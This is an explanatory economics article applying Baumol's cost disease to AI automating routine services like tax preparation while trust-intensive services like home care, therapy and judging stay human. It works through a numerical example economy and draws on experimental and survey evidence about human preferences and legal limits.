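# Baumol's cost disease when AI automates some services but not trust-intensive ones

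## Baumol's argument and the terms it needs

Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of some services to become more expensive relative to everything else because the productivity of the people who provide them hardly grows while that of other workers does. The economist William Baumol set out the idea in the 1960s, first with William Bowen in a study of theatres and orchestras, and then alone in a short mathematical paper. Economists have since used it to explain why hospital bills and college fees rise faster than prices in general. Some prefer the more neutral name "Baumol effect".

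Baumol's argument can now be applied to artificial intelligence. The economist Diane Coyle (2026), in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, thinks free AI tools could replace expensive professional services. Suppose software prepares tax returns and routine leases for almost nothing, while an hour of home care for a frail parent still takes an hour of somebody's time. The questions are whether care becomes more expensive, whether families end up spending more or less on it, and whether the people who used to draft leases find work as carers.

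In Baumol's day, productivity grew quickly in factories and slowly in services. *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry* (Baumol 1995), a lecture for the Office of Health Economics in London, still listed legal services among the laggards, along with health care, education, police protection and restaurants. If AI takes over routine drafting, some services will become leaders while others remain laggards. AI-cheapened services are those that AI can largely produce, so their unit cost falls sharply. Trust-intensive services are those that buyers, the law or the nature of the work require a human to provide or answer for. Baumol's reasoning does not depend on factories, so it applies to this case too if its premises hold.

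### The quartet and the car

In *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), Baumol and Bowen start from the labour that live music requires. In a sentence quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they remark that nobody has managed to perform a 45-minute Schubert quartet with much less than three hours of human labour. The piece takes four players 45 minutes each, as it did in Schubert's lifetime.

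Productivity here means output per hour of labour. A tax preparer who used to finish two returns in a day and now finishes four has doubled her productivity. The quartet cannot double its productivity by playing twice as fast.

The book then describes an imaginary economy that produces only cars and performances of Haydn quartets. Baumol reprinted the passage in his lecture with light editing. Output per hour in the car plants grows by 4 percent a year, and the car workers' pay rises at the same rate. Total labour cost and total output both grow by 4 percent, so the labour cost of a car stays the same, and this can continue indefinitely. The musicians earn less than the car workers but keep their relative position, so their pay also grows by 4 percent a year. They play no more concerts than before, so the cost of each concert rises by 4 percent a year. If they settle for 2 percent, the cost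 rises by 2 percent, and only a complete pay freeze would stop the increase.

Baumol's argument is about the relative price, which is the price of one thing measured in units of another. If a car costs 20,000 dollars and a concert 10,000, the relative price of a concert is half a car. At these rates, it rises to a whole car after eighteen years. This increase doesn't require general inflation, waste or greed.

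Musicians' wages rise even if they play no more than they did, because they could take other jobs. The Incidental Economist's blog post *The Cost Disease*, on Baumol's 2012 book of the same name, quotes his example of a garbage collector whose productivity barely rises. Her employer still has to raise her wage, or she might leave to assemble computers.

### The model of 1967

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, built a model on one premise that he called essential and three that he called incidental. The essential premise is that economic activities are either progressive, with output per hour rising cumulatively, or stagnant, with output per hour rising only now and then. He insisted that an activity's type follows from its technology, above all the role that labour plays in it, and is not an accident of history. The buyer of an air conditioner neither knows nor cares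 how many hours went into making it, but parents care how many pupils share a teacher because the teacher's labour is itself what they are paying for.

The premises treated as incidental are that labour is the only cost, that wages in the two sectors go up and down together, and that money wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. The last is incidental, since it fixes only the general level of prices. But the argument does need some link between wages in the two sectors, even if they are not exactly equal. Baumol conceded this when he wrote that costs would stop rising if someone could seal off the stagnant sector's labour market and hold its wages constant, which he thought most unlikely. The wage premise is still standard. For example, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a recent model of AI and public budgets, assumes that public services and private firms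 pay the same wage. However, Lemoine (2026), in *Why Are Plumbers Paid More in the US?*, argues that competition for workers is only part of the reason why pay in stagnant jobs follows pay elsewhere, and probably not the most important part.

The algebra is short. Let L₁ workers in the stagnant sector produce Y₁ = aL₁, and L₂ workers in the progressive sector produce Y₂ = bL₂eʳᵗ, where a and b are constants, r is the rate of productivity growth and t is time. Both sectors pay the wage W. Cost per unit is the wage bill divided by output, which gives W/a in the stagnant sector and W/(beʳᵗ) in the progressive one. Divide the first by the second and the wage cancels:

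C₁/C₂ = (b/a)eʳᵗ

Baumol's first proposition is that the relative cost of the stagnant service grows at the rate r without limit. It requires only unequal productivity growth and a common wage, so it holds regardless of demand. Baumol wrote in the magazine Policy Options in 2012 that the economist William Nordhaus's study of American industries from 1948 to 2001 had confirmed it.

### What buyers do about it

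His three other propositions, on output, jobs and growth, all depend on the buyers, and here two further terms come in.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how strongly buyers switch between two services when their relative price changes. If care becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to tax preparation, and households cut their purchases of care relative to tax preparation by 0.5 percent, σ is 0.5. Care takes a larger share of spending because its relative price has risen by more than its relative quantity has fallen. If households cut them by 2 percent instead, σ would be 2 and care's share would shrink. If σ is 1, the two changes cancel and care's share stays the same.

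Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for a service grows when income grows by 1 percent and prices stay the same. A household that buys 1.5 percent more care when its income rises by 1 percent has an income elasticity of 1.5 for care. Health spending tends to rise faster than income, but that rise doesn't measure income elasticity, because spending is price times quantity. In a service with the cost disease, part of the rise comes from higher prices.

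Baumol's second proposition covers the case where σ is 1, so households keep spending the same proportion of their money on each sector. The quantity of the stagnant service then falls towards zero relative to the quantity of the progressive one. Baumol concluded that the output of such services tends to decline and perhaps eventually vanish, but his equations imply only the relative decline. If spending shares are constant and everyone earns the same wage, each sector's share of workers is constant too, so the same number of musicians give the same number of concerts every year. For the number of concerts to fall, σ has to be above 1, without an offsetting increase in demand from rising incomes.

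A nominal spending share is the fraction of total spending that goes to something at current prices, while a real share is the same fraction with quantities valued at fixed prices. If the number of concerts stays the same while the quantity of everything else doubles, concerts can keep a nominal share of 10 percent even though their real share, at the original prices, falls from 10 percent to about 5.

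The third proposition instead holds the ratio of the two sectors' real outputs fixed, which could happen because the government subsidises the stagnant service, or because demand for it responds little to price or strongly to income. More and more of the labour force then has to move into that service, and eventually nearly all of it. If each sector starts with half the workers and r is 4 percent, the stagnant sector employs about 88 percent of them after fifty years. Baumol thought that higher education and retailing were following this pattern, while theatres, fine restaurants and hand-made pottery were becoming small luxury trades or passing into the hands of amateurs.

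The fourth proposition follows from the third. With proportions fixed, total output grows at the rate r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), where K is the constant ratio of the two outputs, each measured against its sector's starting productivity. In the same numerical case, growth begins at 2 percent a year and falls below half a percent after fifty years. Growth approaches zero, so output rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. The result requires fixed real proportions, a constant labour force and no productivity growth in the stagnant sector. If productivity there grew by 1 percent a year, output growth would settle at 1 percent.

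### An example economy

An example economy has 100 workers. Fifty work in a service that AI will make cheaper, such as tax preparation, and fifty in a trust-intensive one, such as home care. Each worker produces one unit. Labour is the only cost, competition keeps prices at cost, and workers can change jobs freely, so both jobs pay the same wage. With prices measured in units of that wage, a tax return and a unit of care each cost 1.

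Now AI raises output per worker in tax returns tenfold. A return takes a tenth of the labour, so its price falls from 1 to 0.1, while a unit of care still costs 1. The relative price of care has risen tenfold, from one return to ten, although home carers work the same hours for the same wage and look after the same number of people.

Families would still feel that care had become expensive, because actual pay is not measured in these units. In Baumol's version, money wages rise with productivity in the progressive sector, so the wage rises to 10, a tax return still costs 1, and the price of a unit of care rises from 1 to 10. Only the units differ, so under either convention a day's pay still buys a day's care, and now buys ten times as many tax returns.

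The economy can also have more of both than the 50 of each it started with. If no one changes jobs, it makes 500 returns and 50 units of care. If ten tax preparers become carers, it makes 400 returns and 60 units of care. In his lecture, Baumol credited the economist David Bradford with the general point: if productivity rises in nearly every sector and falls in none, it is a tautology that consumers can have more of everything. Which combination households choose depends on their σ and their income elasticity.

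### Why "disease" misleads

Baumol told an interviewer in Eastman School of Music's *Symphony Orchestra Economics* that the disease is "named after its symptom". Its cause is productivity growth in other sectors. The economist Alex Tabarrok explains in *William Baumol and the Cost Disease* that all prices are relative, so if some things get cheaper, others must get more expensive, and we should look for the cause in the sector that is improving. Baumol observed in *Policy Options* that if productivity growth stopped in every industry, the cost disease would stop as well, but poverty would be far worse.

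The same article recounts a handwritten note Baumol had received many years earlier from the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson. Without disputing the cost disease, she pointed out that the real cost of anything is the human labour that goes into it, and that this cost was falling in practically every industry, quickly in some and slowly in others. Baumol agreed at once, but admitted that it took him much longer to see the implication that however painful the bills for medicine and education become, "society can afford them".

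In Baumol's projections, health care takes a growing share of income but remains affordable. The Incidental Economist sets out an extrapolation from his 2012 book in which American health care rises from 15 percent of income in 2005 to 62 percent in 2105. Income per head grows eightfold over the same period, so for every 100 dollars of income in 2005, the amount left after health care rises from 85 dollars to about 300. In his 1995 lecture, health care rises from 12 percent of American spending in 1990 to more than 35 percent in 2040, while its real share does not change. There Baumol compared the economy to a car whose steering wheel gets more expensive every year while the rest gets cheaper so fast that the whole car costs less, which means the steering wheel remains affordable.

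The lecture assumes that overall productivity keeps growing by 2 percent a year. This is in some tension with the fourth proposition of the 1967 model, which implies that growth slows as the stagnant services take up more of the economy. Baumol acknowledged the problem and said that he had assumed a steady rate for simplicity. Slower growth makes the eventual gain smaller but does not turn it into a loss.

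The main weakness of Baumol's argument is that it concerns what society as a whole can afford. A country may be able to afford care even if some of its people cannot, and Baumol did not claim otherwise. A passage from the 2012 book, reproduced in Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, warns of a future with abundant material goods in which many requisites of a good life are "too scarce, especially for the poor".

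In the example economy, a pensioner can lose out even though their pension keeps pace with the measured cost of living. Before AI, the pension bought one tax return and one unit of care, and the government adjusts it to the cost of that basket. AI cuts the basket's cost from 2 to 1.1, so the pension falls from 2 to 1.1 and still buys the same basket. If the pensioner then falls ill and needs only care, the new pension buys 1.1 units, whereas the old one would have bought 2. A worker's wage still buys as much care as before.

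Workers are safe in this example only because labour is the sole cost, so the whole gain from AI reaches them through wages and cheaper tax returns. Baumol listed that assumption as inessential, which is true for the direction of relative costs but not for affordability. If the owners of the software and chips keep a large part of the gain, average income can rise as Baumol expected while a tax preparer who has lost their job must still pay a care worker's hourly wage for an hour of care.

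## What makes a service trust-intensive

The definition of a trust-intensive service combines demands from buyers, the law and the work itself, which have little to do with one another. For example, a frail man who needs help at home might have human care for several reasons. Perhaps no machine can yet lift him safely out of the bath. His daughter may want someone to be accountable if he falls, and he may enjoy his carer's visits. The state may allow only a licensed nurse to give him his injections. Any one of these reasons could keep a human involved in his care, and any of them could change without the others changing.

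It matters which of them is at work, because a service suffers from the cost disease only as long as something keeps people doing the work. In the example economy, AI raised the relative price of a unit of care from one tax return to ten. If a robot later raised output per carer tenfold too, the relative price would fall back to one. If instead customers could choose between robot care priced at 0.1 and human care still priced at 1, human carers would keep only the customers willing to pay the extra 0.9 for a person.

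### Four reasons and how long they last

The simplest reason for a service to stay human is that machines cannot yet do the work. Baumol's 1967 model needed no other reason, since he held that an activity's technology determines its type. This reason is also the least durable, because it disappears once engineers solve the problem, which they sometimes do quickly. For example, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) note in *Voice AI in Firms* that until recently only humans could start and sustain a long spoken conversation with one another. By the time they wrote, a recruitment firm's voice agent had interviewed tens of thousands of job applicants.

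A second reason a service can be trust-intensive is that someone must be accountable for it. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A patient whose back pain disappears after an operation does not know whether she needed the operation. Buyers of such services rely instead on a licence, a reputation or the ability to sue. Software cannot lose a licence or pay damages, so a person or company has to be accountable for its work, but they need not do the work themselves. One doctor could answer for a hundred machine-read scans a day, and a company with a good insurer could guarantee the results without any doctor. Accountability therefore preserves the need for a professional to approve the work more than the need for her to do it. This barrier to automation will probably weaken slowly, since insurers want a long record of errors before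 they will price the risk.

Some buyers want a person to perform a service even when a machine could do it. The player piano went on sale in the 1890s and could do everything a bar pianist did. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that hotels and bars still hire pianists, and that the United States now has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. A reader's comment under the essay notes that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only about two and a half times. The preference for human musicians has therefore survived 130 years of competition from machines, but musicians are a smaller share of the population than they were in 1900. Better engineering cannot remove this preference, because a better machine is still not a person, but a large enough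 gap in price or quality can outweigh it. The essay concedes that the musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs for that reason.

Finally, the law may require a human to perform a service. A legislature can repeal such a requirement with one vote, but it may last for decades if the licensed profession defends it. Lawmakers usually impose it because they believe one of the other reasons applies, most often accountability, but it can stay in force after they no longer believe that.

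### Relational work and human-intrinsic goods

The "relational sector" described by the economist Alex Imas overlaps with this classification. Google DeepMind has appointed Imas "Director of AGI Economics", according to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026). His *What will be scarce?* defines the sector as covering goods and services that buyers value partly because a person is involved in providing them. That definition covers only the preference for humans, but his examples go further. They include nurses, teachers, therapists and childcare workers along with craft brewers and live performers, and hospitals employ nurses partly because no machine can do all that nurses do. Imas acknowledges that a sector may be hard to automate either for technical reasons or because its value depends on not being automated. But his figure of nearly 50 million Americans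 employed in education, care, hospitality and similar services combines the two, so it doesn't show how many of those jobs would remain if machines could do the work.

The economist Philip Trammell uses a stricter term in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A good is "human-intrinsic" if its description includes a human. Putting on a concert, for example, partly means employing human performers, even if robots could play just as well. Having been hard to automate does not by itself make haircuts, nursing or teaching human-intrinsic. Trammell attributes that difficulty to a "moat", meaning that nothing else in nature or industry could match human minds and hands, which is the same as the capability reason.

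He doubts that the preference for humans will last once humans have no other advantage. Only one company can sell Coca-Cola, he observes, yet its original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, because other firms kept inventing drinks that people liked. He also argues that because watching a human performer takes up an evening, some people would turn down even a free performance if machines offered something far better to do. This argument is stronger for leisure, where the alternatives compete for the same hours, than for care, where a frail man has to spend the half hour being washed whoever washes him.

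Neither term covers accountability or law. A radiologist who signs reports on scans for patients she never meets does trust-intensive work, although hardly anyone would call it relational and the scan can be described without mentioning a human.

### What people choose when they have a choice

Imas bases his view of human preferences partly on experiments about exclusivity. In work with Kristof Madarász, participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that the experimenters would prevent some randomly chosen people from getting it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for physical art prints, varying the descriptions of how much AI was used and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to the value of an AI-generated one. Imas and Mandel think this is because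 people see anything made even partly with AI as always reproducible.

These percentages measure how much scarcity adds to the value of each kind of print, not how much more people pay for human work than for AI work. If both prints were worth the same when many copies existed, a single human-made print would be worth about 1.19 times as much as a single AI-made one, which is a small premium next to the tenfold cost gap in the example economy. Applying the result to nurses also relies on analogy, because an hour of care, unlike a print, never exists in multiple copies.

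Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the preference for human work more directly in *Creative destruction* and found none. They ran three studies of a small market for computer games, with 1,025 American participants. In the first, 296 people each designed three simple games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. The experimenters also had an AI design games alone, with one prompt and no chance to try out the result. Participants then stated the most they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain black-and-white version it came from, under a rule that rewarded honest answers. On average they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. In the later studies, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI.

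To test whether buyers care who made a game, the experimenters told only some of them. Without labels, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human ones. Labels reduced that lead to 6.0 cents, a change well within chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Buyers remembered the label correctly for 93 percent of the games, so they had not overlooked it.

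The design limits what this result shows, because the human designers also worked with an AI and buyers could see this on the labels. If Imas and Mandel are right that any involvement of AI spoils the sense that an object is unique, buyers may not have valued something "designed by another participant who worked with an AI" as human work. Buyers also never met the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between particular producers and consumers might bring out a preference that a label cannot. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence about anonymous digital products, but much weaker evidence about a carer who comes to the same house every morning.

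The experiment is also the best evidence on human-provenance certification, meaning schemes that vouch that a person made a product or performed a service. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to be among the new jobs. Such a certificate is worth paying for only if buyers cannot see who did the work and mind whether it was a person. In the games market, buyers could not tell, putting the chance that a human had designed a game at 59 percent for the AI's games and 58 percent for the human ones, but they did not mind. Buyers of paintings mind a great deal. A supposed Picasso described in the Economic Innovation Group's essay sold for 2 million dollars and turned out in 2008 to be a perfect-looking forgery. Most care needs no certificate because the carer is there in person. In counselling by text message and online tutoring, buyers cannot see who does the work, and the temptation to cheat grows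 with the cost gap between human and machine work. In the example economy, a seller who passes off machine work costing 0.1 as human work costing 1 gains 0.9 on every unit.

*Human or Robot?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied parcel stations at 32 Chinese universities between January and November 2024, where users could pay for delivery by a courier or a small robot vehicle. Robots carried 57 percent of the 241,517 parcels delivered. These customers were a select group, since people fetched another 7.2 million parcels themselves, and price affected their choice. Bad weather made people 1.6 percent less likely to pick the robot. They were 11.5 percent more likely to pick it for condoms, lingerie and similar goods, which Li, Ma and colleagues attribute to robots not judging them. This suggests that in embarrassing transactions, some buyers would pay to avoid dealing with a person.

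The other setting is the job interview. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, which received 70,884 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent that introduced itself as an AI, or a choice between the two. Applicants knew that human recruiters would make every hiring decision. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human, a 12 percent increase. The AI group was also 17 percent more likely to be hired and still in the job after a month. The 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired this way were no less productive. Among applicants who could choose, 78 percent took the AI.

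About 60 percent of the firm's own recruiters had forecast that AI-led interviews would be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Jabarian suggests that convenience explains part of the applicants' choice, since the AI is always available. Applicants did rate the conversation as less natural, and 5 percent of those the AI interviewed ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cautions that the experiment's scope of one provider, one labour market and one kind of job limits how far the result generalises. The experiment also tested only the preference for a human listener, since a person remained accountable for the decision.

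### What people say they would refuse

Surveys give a more cautious picture, at least for some occupations. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, first with current AI and then with an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that the share of occupations the public would automate rose from 30 percent with current AI to 58 percent with the imagined one. The public still objected on principle to automating another 12 percent, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). On a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and administrative law judges 5.62, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

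The study asks about an imagined AI with no defects, so it can separate concerns about capability from other objections. It is less good at separating those other objections from each other. A respondent who finds an AI judge repugnant may want somebody to hold responsible, or may think that a person ought to judge persons. The scores for single occupations are also rough, because the survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation if they were evenly spread.

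For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI about chores and decisions in their own lives. Between April and July 2026, each respondent rated nine tasks from a set of 45 by how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, with 32 percent of answers refusing AI altogether and 44 percent valuing a one-time service at zero dollars. When respondents described the help they wanted with emotional distress, they described a collaborator far more often than a replacement. Across all tasks, they trusted a human worker and a human working with AI about equally, and AI alone somewhat less.

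People's actual choices deserve more weight than their survey answers, and where both exist, people accepted machines more readily than anyone had forecast. But the observed choices concern parcels, brief games and interviews for call-centre work. No comparable experiment has offered a real choice at real prices in the occupations that people declare off limits. For example, nobody has randomly offered families a human carer at one price and an equally good robot at a tenth of that price. The surveys' 12 percent could therefore be a firm limit or a polite answer to a hypothetical question, and present evidence does not settle which.

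There are hints that resistance fades as people get used to machines. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 points on the five-step scale, after controlling for trust in AI and other differences. But people who like automation are also more likely to have tried it, so the direction of causation is unclear. At the parcel stations, habit reinforced both choices. Customers who had last chosen a robot were 24.6 percent more likely to choose one again, and those who had last chosen a courier were 49.7 percent less likely to choose a robot.

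In restaurants, the preference for human service has faded little, even over a longer period. Tablets that take orders and payments reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013 and have since spread to thousands of restaurants. Yet the Economic Innovation Group counts 1.9 million waiters in the United States and cites an official forecast of a 1 percent decline over the next decade. Olive Garden puts tablets on its tables and keeps its waiters. Familiarity seems to reduce doubts about whether a machine can do the job, but it does not obviously reduce the wish for company.

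### Where the law requires a person

Therapy has the clearest legal limits on AI. Nevada restricted AI therapy first, and Illinois followed on 1 August 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. The Act bars anyone from using AI for therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support, according to the state licensing department's release, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight* adds that AI may not interact directly with patients, detect their emotions or produce treatment plans that no clinician has reviewed. AI may send appointment reminders and analyse anonymised data, provided that the professional keeps full responsibility and the patient consents. Violators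 risk fines of up to 10,000 dollars.

The Act's statement of purpose concerns qualifications and doesn't mention human warmth. It aims to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems", so it treats the software as another unlicensed practitioner. An unlicensed human may not sell therapy either. But the Act exempts peer support and religious counselling, as levon003 (2025) notes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, so a volunteer or a priest may listen to someone in distress without a licence. That exemption would be hard to justify on competence alone, which suggests that lawmakers also gave some weight to the human relationship or to religious freedom.

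The permitted uses of AI affect costs as much as the ban does. A therapist in Illinois can use AI for her paperwork and see more patients in a week, but each session still takes her an hour because the law keeps AI from making it more productive.

### Seven hard cases

Courier work is the easiest case. People keep the job only because robots cannot yet do all of it. On the Chinese campuses, robots already handle short, level routes in fair weather, and better ones would handle the remaining obstacles, such as stairs and storms. Delivery is therefore not trust-intensive in any lasting sense.

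Radiology is trust-intensive because someone has to be accountable for the reading. Most patients never meet the doctor who reads their scan, so they have little personal attachment to that doctor, and they cannot judge the reading themselves. This reason would disappear if a hospital, manufacturer or insurer accepted liability for readings that no doctor had checked, and regulators allowed it. The case for a human check is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor who reviews an AI's reading may make it less accurate. Research that Jabarian and Henkel cite found that people give AI predictions in radiology too little weight.

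Imas cites Starbucks baristas as evidence that customers want to be served by people. Starbucks spent years automating its coffee-making, then decided this had been a mistake and began to hire more baristas per store. Machines make good coffee, so the argument rests on customers preferring human staff. But Starbucks's chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and the return of comfortable seats, and only the notes need a barista. The evidence is also one firm's account of its own strategy. Customers who sit for an hour may value the staff, but those who collect a coffee on the way to work probably would not miss them if a machine were cheaper or faster.

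Several things protect therapists from being replaced by AI. Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed people, patients can seldom tell good treatment from bad, and many want a human to understand them. Repealing the law would remove only the first protection. Wheeler and colleagues' survey suggests that about a third of people would still refuse AI for emotional support, and that many of the others would use it alongside a person. Therapists would lose some routine work but keep the patients for whom being understood by a person is the treatment.

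Whether teaching is trust-intensive depends on the pupil's age. Respondents to the same survey trusted AI more for learning than for any other part of life, and only 10 percent of answers refused it there, so an adult who wants to learn Spanish has little reason left to insist on a human. Parents of a five-year-old are buying supervision and company as well as instruction. The high repugnance score for childcare workers suggests that parents prefer a human for this, apart from the lack of capable machines. That preference would disappear only if parents were content to leave a child with a robot all day. The parents in Baumol's argument, who care how many pupils share a teacher, are mostly parents of young children.

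The judge differs from the others because no one buys the service. The parties to a case do not choose between a human judge and a cheaper machine, so price and habit cannot weaken the judge's position as they do a courier's. The law reserves the job for humans because the loser must be able to accept the ruling as coming from somebody with the authority to make it and the duty to give reasons. Greater accuracy alone would not enable a machine to meet that demand. A legislature would have to transfer the power, and would probably begin with small claims where both sides agree to it.

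That leaves the home care aide, the trust-intensive worker in the example economy. Today she is protected from automation mainly because machines can't yet lift, wash and dress people in cramped rooms that are arranged differently in every household. Friis and Riley's respondents also put caregiving among the jobs they would refuse to automate on principle. Yet the parcel data suggest that some people would rather not be seen by another person in matters involving their bodies, and an old man who wants company at lunch may prefer a machine to help him in the bathroom. A safe and affordable robot could take over the lifting and washing, leaving the aide to provide company. The assumption that a carer will always look after the same number of people therefore depends on the limits of robotics at least as much as on trust.

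## When human services become dearer, and when they do not

In the example economy, the price of care rises from one tax return to ten because carers become no more productive, workers can change jobs freely, pay rises with productivity, and competition makes sellers pass savings on to buyers. No real economy fully meets any of these four conditions. Relaxing some of them changes only the size of the increase, while relaxing others can reverse it.

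The simplest assumption to relax is that carers become no more productive. As long as both jobs pay the same, the price of care relative to tax returns depends on the ratio of the two productivity gains. If carers became 25 percent more productive while tax preparers became ten times as productive, a unit of care would cost as much as eight tax returns instead of ten.

A one-time productivity gain only delays the cost disease. Suppose the Illinois therapist who hands her paperwork to AI used to spend thirty hours a week with patients and ten on notes and insurance forms. She can now see a third more patients, so each session takes a quarter less labour. But she can save those ten hours only once, and if tax software keeps improving, the relative price of her sessions starts to rise again.

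A longer-lasting cure requires a different way of providing the service. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok 2019), a study of American prices since 1950, describes the Math Emporium at Virginia Tech. Eight thousand students a year learn introductory mathematics there on computers, and a student who wants help from a person puts a red cup on the monitor. Four instructors run seven courses, and more students pass than before. This works because the students, unlike the parents of a five-year-old, want little more than the instruction.

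### Workers who cannot change jobs

Suppose next that no tax preparer can become a carer, perhaps because the training takes years or the state limits the number of licences. Fifty tax preparers now complete 500 returns, and fifty carers still provide 50 units of care. These quantities are fixed, so the price must adjust until households want to buy exactly what the economy produces.

If σ is constant, the quantity of care relative to returns equals the relative price of care raised to the power −σ. That quantity has fallen from 1 to 0.1, because there are now ten returns for every unit of care. With σ at 0.5, the relative price p must satisfy

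0.1 = p^(−0.5), so p = 100.

A unit of care now costs a hundred tax returns. A carer produces one unit of care while a tax preparer produces ten returns, so carers earn ten times as much as tax preparers, although carers' own work has not changed. Before AI, a tax preparer's pay would have bought one unit of care, and now it buys a tenth of one. Tax preparers are more productive but worse off, because customers did not want many more returns and the extra supply drove the price down.

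The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 1, the relative price of care rises to ten and both jobs pay the same, just as if workers could move. If it is 2, customers readily switch to cheap returns, the relative price rises only to about 3.2, and carers earn less than a third of what tax preparers do. Care becomes more expensive relative to returns in all three cases. When workers cannot change jobs, the increase is larger than Baumol's if σ is below 1 and smaller if it is above 1.

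Even a little movement of workers into care lowers its relative price a lot. With σ at 0.5, if ten tax preparers retrain as carers, the economy produces 400 returns and 60 units of care. The relative price of care drops from 100 to about 44, and carers earn about four and a half times as much as tax preparers. When about 26 have moved, pay is equal again and the relative price returns to ten. The price of a service that workers can enter after a short course should therefore come close to Baumol's prediction fairly soon, while the price of one that requires long training and a licence could stay above it for years.

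### When displaced workers crowd into care

In the example so far, AI makes tax preparers faster, and they keep their jobs unless they choose to leave. If software instead does the work without them, they have to look for jobs elsewhere. Their move into care work may push down pay there, depending on how much capital there is.

Suppose the example economy also has 200 machines, each producing one unit of manufactured goods. Households always spend a third of their money on goods, a third on returns and a third on care, so σ is 1. Before AI, 50 workers prepare returns and 50 provide care. The 100 workers receive two-thirds of all spending and the machines' owners receive one-third, so each worker earns four times what each machine earns its owner. A unit of care costs four units of goods.

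Then new software allows any machine to prepare one return instead of making one unit of goods. Half the machines switch to returns, and all 100 workers end up in care. The machines' owners now receive two-thirds of spending and the workers one-third. A worker earns only as much as a machine, and a unit of care costs one unit of goods instead of four. Care has become 37 percent cheaper relative to an average of all three prices because the people who provide it have become poorer. Total output has risen, but the gain has gone to the owners of the machines.

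More machines reverse this. If the stock doubles to 400, the price of care relative to the average and the purchasing power of a worker's pay both go back to their starting levels. With 800, a unit of care again costs four units of goods, and it trades for four tax returns instead of one. Better machines help in the same way. With the original 200, workers break even if each machine can prepare four tax returns instead of one.

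This last result fits a 2026 AI Frontiers commentary, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, which argues that workers should hope any AI that takes over their jobs is far better at them than they are. AI that is only slightly better could eliminate jobs without making much of anything cheaper. In the commentary's main historical example, farming once employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers and now employs less than 2 percent, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold since the late eighteenth century. But that change took two centuries, which gave the displaced farm workers' descendants time to move and the country time to accumulate machines.

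The supply of capital matters because new machines help wages in two ways. They make automated products cheaper, and they give each remaining worker more capital to work with. If investors add machines whenever the return exceeds its usual level, the shortage in the example is temporary. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, show under assumptions they consider plausible that new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the data. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers the wage only if it substitutes for labour more closely than existing estimates suggest. Within the range of those estimates, wages rise but output rises faster, so workers receive a smaller share of national income.

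These results favour Baumol's premise over the long run, but they concern the average wage. The price of care depends on what carers could earn elsewhere, which may fall while the average rises. The cost of capital matters too. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, the unit cost of labour-intensive public services rises with the cost of labour relative to capital, so a shortage of computers or machines would limit that increase by making capital more expensive.

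### Savings that do not reach the buyer

Pass-through is the fraction of a cost saving that reaches the customer as a lower price. In the example economy, competition makes pass-through complete. A markup, the margin between price and cost, does not by itself prevent this. A firm that charges 20 percent above cost both before and after adopting AI still cuts its price in proportion to its cost. The relative price of care rises less than it would under full pass-through only if the firm widens its markup.

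A firm can keep its price well above its costs after automating if its rivals have not caught up. If one tax firm can prepare a return for 0.1 and its nearest competitor still needs 0.6, the firm can charge just under 0.6 and keep every customer. A unit of care that costs 1 then costs as much as about 1.7 returns instead of ten, and the firm earns a profit of about 0.5 on each return. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on generative AI, uses this kind of pricing in its model. The leading firm in each sector sells a better service than a generic alternative and charges exactly what that advantage is worth to buyers. When AI cuts the firm's own costs, its price does not change. However, the generic suppliers buy AI from the same company as the leading firm, so if that company raises its fees, prices rise everywhere.

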